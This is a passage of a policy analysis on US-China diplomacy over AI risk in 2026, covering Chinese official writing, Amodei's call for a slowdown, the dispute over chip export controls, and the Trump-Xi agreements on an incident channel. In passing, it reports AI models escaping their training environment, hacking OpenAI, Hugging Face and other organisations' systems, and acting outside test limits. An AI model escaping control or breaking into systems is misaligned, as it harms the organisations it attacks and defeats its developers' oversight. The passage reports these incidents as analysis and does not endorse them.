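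Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports Sheehan's view but adds that some readers may take the essay for the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. The phrase for "intelligence explosion" is ambiguous, since some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. On 27 November the journal's website repeated the passage about survival word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors do not seem to have regretted it.

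*Qiushi* is written in Chinese and mainly for Party officials, so the warning is better evidence of real concern than a speech at the United Nations would be. But the editors know that foreign analysts also read the journal, and the essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump.

The rest of the essay is less alarming. The sentence about survival comes at the end of a list that includes deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then blames "certain countries" for repeated export controls and for bypassing the UN with small clubs. The essay's proposals include warning systems, emergency plans and red lines, but also room for industry to experiment. Qing Yuan also argues that international cooperation should start with less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief.

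A writer mainly worried about extinction would probably have started with a different subject, but Qing Yuan says the great powers do not trust each other enough for harder subjects, which is plausible. The essay does not call for a slowdown. It is good evidence that the Party lets its own officials read about the danger, and weaker evidence that the danger is affecting how fast China builds AI.

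In October a Shanghai news site also published an interview with Nicolas Miailhe, a French campaigner for AI safety, and the website of a Party youth newspaper reprinted it. In the interview, Zhang (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, Miailhe discusses a one-in-five chance that AI will destroy humanity and says that the race has to slow. Officials who wanted only foreigners to be afraid would have had little reason to let Chinese readers see this.

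### The American case for reading it as strategy

American analysts who distrust Chinese statements about AI rarely need to claim that Beijing invented the danger. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, wrote that AI safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but remained tied to geopolitical competition. In this report's terms, that is close to exploited fear.

China Media Project, which studies Chinese political language, argues that China's idea of safe AI diverges fundamentally from the Western one. Lee explains that this can arise because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it can cover a model that escapes its developers as well as a chatbot that criticises the Party. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he says that AI must stay under human control.

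Soviet and American leaders meant the same thing by nuclear war. But when a Chinese speaker warns about AI, an American official has to work out which danger the speaker has in mind before judging whether the warning is sincere. Chen Yixin, for example, may sincerely fear political unrest without giving much thought to extinction.

Chinese companies' behaviour also gives sceptics reason to doubt China's warnings. Only five of the country's ten leading developers published any safety evaluation with a release over the previous year, according to Concordia figures cited by Thorbecke. jacquesthibs reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Lee adds that the Chinese military's public doctrine shows little sign of anyone arguing for restraint.

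There is a fair case for calling all this a peace offensive. China has issued a series of appeals, set up an international organisation to promote them and courted developing countries. The appeals might weaken Western defences, in this case the chip export controls, which Chinese officials and journals criticise in the same speeches and essays that call for safety. But Soviet campaigners wanted NATO to give up particular weapons, while Beijing has not asked American companies to stop building AI. The new organisation is also openly a Chinese government project, so it does not fit the definition of a front.

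### "Fearmongering" and a "Cold War playbook"

On the weekend of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on the world to slow development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Their warnings followed a summer of AI accidents. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of its training environment in July and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Evaluators later caught other systems acting outside the limits of their tests, including Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

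Amodei wrote that pacing AI would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on advanced chips. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's remarks a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports both reactions and the passages that provoked them.

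The Chinese complaint was therefore about something Amodei had actually proposed, and more about the remedy than the danger. On the same day, Chen (2026) listed recent safety disclosures in the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, including four incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' real systems. Chen did not suggest that the companies had made these up. Xin Qiang, an American studies scholar at Fudan University, told the newspaper that a winner of the AI race could not escape the risks of AI, and that governance must not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages".

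This suspicion was older than Amodei's essay. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China, according to Thorbecke. Chinese officials had seen Washington use national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and AI safety could serve the same purpose.

Some outsiders shared part of the concern. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the British institute Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argued that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

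Chinese officials might also sincerely be less frightened of AI than Amodei is. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) begins with how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI. It could shut it down, black out the internet and round up the people responsible. Officials with that much power over networks and companies may believe, rightly or wrongly, that they could stop a dangerous system.

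### How a slowdown could preserve a lead

To illustrate the Chinese argument, suppose American companies are eight months ahead and both countries agree to work at half speed. The gap stays the same, but China now needs 16 months instead of eight to reach the level the Americans have already reached. If only the Americans slow to half speed, China catches up in 16 months.

If chip controls held China to three-quarters of the speed it would otherwise manage, American companies could also slow to three-quarters of their speed and keep their whole lead for as long as the controls worked. Chen cites a Reuters report that Amodei wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could while preserving that lead. Under that condition, American companies would need the export controls in order to be careful for more than a few months. From Beijing, the plan looks like slowing China down so that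 America can take its time.

China would still gain something from an equal slowdown, because an AI that escaped control could harm China wherever it was built. A government that thought extinction likely would probably accept staying in second place for longer. But it would have to trust Washington to slow down too, because most of the benefit would disappear if Washington did not. A Chinese refusal of such an offer is therefore weak evidence of indifference to the danger, as Soviet refusals of inspection were.

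A Chinese counter-offer to slow down on both sides if Washington lifted the chip controls would be more informative, because Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to make it if they thought speed itself was dangerous. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, explained Beijing's attitude differently in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). He said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

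Americans use a similar argument against slowing down. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears that America has to slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. He interviewed a dozen experts because the argument depends on a claim about China, and many people who make that claim admit they know little about it.

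### Trump and the charge that restraint helps China

Donald Trump was as dismissive of the American warnings as Beijing was. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, "Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...", September 2026). The same month he denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China, according to Lee. Chinese state media, meanwhile, were calling a slowdown a plan to hold China back.

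Both claims could be partly right, because they concern different slowdowns. China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, but the United States could preserve its lead if it kept its chip controls while slowing down. Neither result bears on whether the AI systems are dangerous.

Trump's charge, as Lee reports it, is about who would benefit from restraint. A claim that Beijing is funding the warnings or protests against AI would need different evidence. Reagan lacked such evidence when he said that foreign agents had helped create the nuclear freeze movement. Anyone who alleges foreign funding of AI protests should show who paid, which group received the money and what it did differently as a result.

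Trump's government has been more cautious about AI than his speeches suggest. It set up a pre-release review of advanced models, which the German Marshall Fund describes as strident, if nominally voluntary. A Chinese analyst who relied only on the president's posts would conclude that Washington saw no danger. Officials were evidently worried, though perhaps mainly about cyberattacks rather than extinction. Soviet generals in the 1970s also sounded less afraid than their secret studies gave them reason to be.

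### The September summit

Trump and Xi had agreed at an earlier summit in 2026 to cooperate on AI "guardrails". Lawfare called this one of the meeting's few concrete results, but said it was unclear how the two countries would work together when both feared that slowing down meant losing.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each government alert the other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Americans left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. This made agreement easier but did not address Beijing's main grievance.

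Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the talks, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he and China both wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up the channel for incidents, but neither agreed to slow AI development.

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts together. They match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Trump dislikes the term artificial intelligence and uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the difference matters less than it seems to. But according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term,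 though nothing in the Chinese text indicates this.

In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, argued that the two governments needed to be in the habit of talking before a crisis came, and saw the incident line as a step towards that habit. Setting up the line required little of either government, but using it would be harder, because a government that reported an escaped model would be admitting that one of its own companies had lost control, and might reveal how capable the model was. A prompt warning from either side would therefore be much better evidence of real concern than the agreement itself.

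### Shenzhen, and what each side says was agreed

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the United States and China. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

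Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. That day Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to cooperate on its dangers, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

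| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | An "SI Dialogue", with the next exchange by November | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November |
| Incident channel, September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Common rules, November | Trump: "joint guardrails" | A short record saying that both countries should keep AI under human control |
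| Military decisions, November | Bessent: humans always involved | No written confirmation after the talks |

The September accounts are so similar that officials had clearly negotiated the wording. In November, the Americans described more than China put in writing. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Voice of America (November 2026), in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...", reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military agreement.

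The missing text matters because the two governments have put such a promise in writing before. In November 2024 both recorded that Xi and President Biden wanted humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent may have described the 2026 conversation accurately, but unless the promise is in writing, either government can later say it meant something narrower. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither side had explained how the military agreement would work.

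The rivalry over chips continued that same week. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the things that could strain the improved relationship. Chinese officials who already believed that Washington was using AI safety to contain China probably did not change their minds in Shenzhen.

### Where the Cold War comparison holds

Each side prefers a remedy that suits it, as in the 1950 dispute over banning the bomb. Amodei wants to slow down and keep the chip controls, while Qing Yuan wants to share the technology and end the controls. These preferences show that both sides are bargaining, but they are poor evidence of whether anyone is afraid.

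Continuing to build is also poor evidence of whether a warning is sincere, though Goure used it against Soviet leaders. Critics can use it against Anthropic and OpenAI, which warn of disaster but keep training larger models, and Thorbecke suggests that Silicon Valley should tone down its warnings if it doesn't intend to act on them. But a company that only wants attention would keep building, and one that fears AI may do the same because it thinks a less careful rival would otherwise build more powerful AI first.

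Inspection could expose Chinese weakness, as it would have exposed Soviet weakness in Khrushchev's time. American officials would like to know how many advanced chips Chinese companies have, how they got them and how well China's own chips work. An inspector who counted the chips in Chinese data centres would learn all of this, and Washington could use the information to tighten the export controls. China would have a reason to keep inspectors out even if it intended to honour an agreement.

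### Where it breaks down

The Soviet government backed the Soviet peace campaigns, but the American warnings of 2026 came mainly from private companies, and the president attacked them. If Beijing assumes that American executives speak for their government, it may be projecting its own system, in which the heads of large institutions often have to. Such a mistake would be understandable, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the American government both want to keep advanced chips from China.

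The companies' motives are hard to sort out. Strict rules could protect the leading laboratories from smaller competitors, and calling a product dangerously powerful may advertise it. But the warnings also invite lawsuits and regulation, and they angered a president who could hurt the companies. Outsiders can look for a costly signal here too. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Letting a competitor look for faults would have been much better evidence of concern than another essay.

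AI also differs from nuclear weapons because a country's own AI could harm it without any enemy. A Soviet leader who feared nuclear war could not make his country safe by giving up his missiles, since the American ones would remain. A Chinese or American leader who fears an escaped model can reduce part of the danger alone, by making domestic companies test their systems and report accidents. Failing to require this is therefore stronger evidence of indifference than refusing to disarm was in the Cold War. It isn't conclusive, because a leader who fears AI might still reject safety rules that could slow domestic companies while a rival's model could still escape.

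A foreign analyst could judge either country's sincerity better by watching what companies have to do before releasing a model than by comparing speeches. Both countries have mixed records. China's official framework names loss of control as a risk, but half of a group of leading Chinese developers published no safety evaluations. The US government reviews models before release, but the president calls the danger a hoax.

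Outsiders also have more evidence about the danger of AI than they had about nuclear winter, which nobody could test without burning cities. Researchers can test an AI system and publish what it did. Amodei may have had a commercial motive for talking about the escapes of July 2026, but they did happen. Many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, and promote this partly by saying that security teams can inspect them, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). American laboratories could therefore check some Chinese safety claims without permission. Chinese researchers have less access to the leading American models, because most are closed and Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China.

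An agreement to slow AI development would be much harder to verify than the INF Treaty, under which inspectors had missiles to count. Large data centres are easy to find because they need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity, but an inspector could not tell by looking at the chips whether they were running a customer chatbot or training a forbidden model. A finished model is a set of files that someone can copy in hours and hide on ordinary storage devices.

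Better software can also loosen a treaty's limit on computing. Suppose a treaty capped the computing used in each training run, and researchers then found a way to get the same result with half as much. Both countries could legally build models that would have needed twice the limit when they signed. Missile limits never loosened in quite this way, although engineers could make the permitted missiles more accurate. A government that sincerely wanted to slow down would have to keep asking to lower the limit, and a rival could easily mistake each request for an attempt to gain an advantage.
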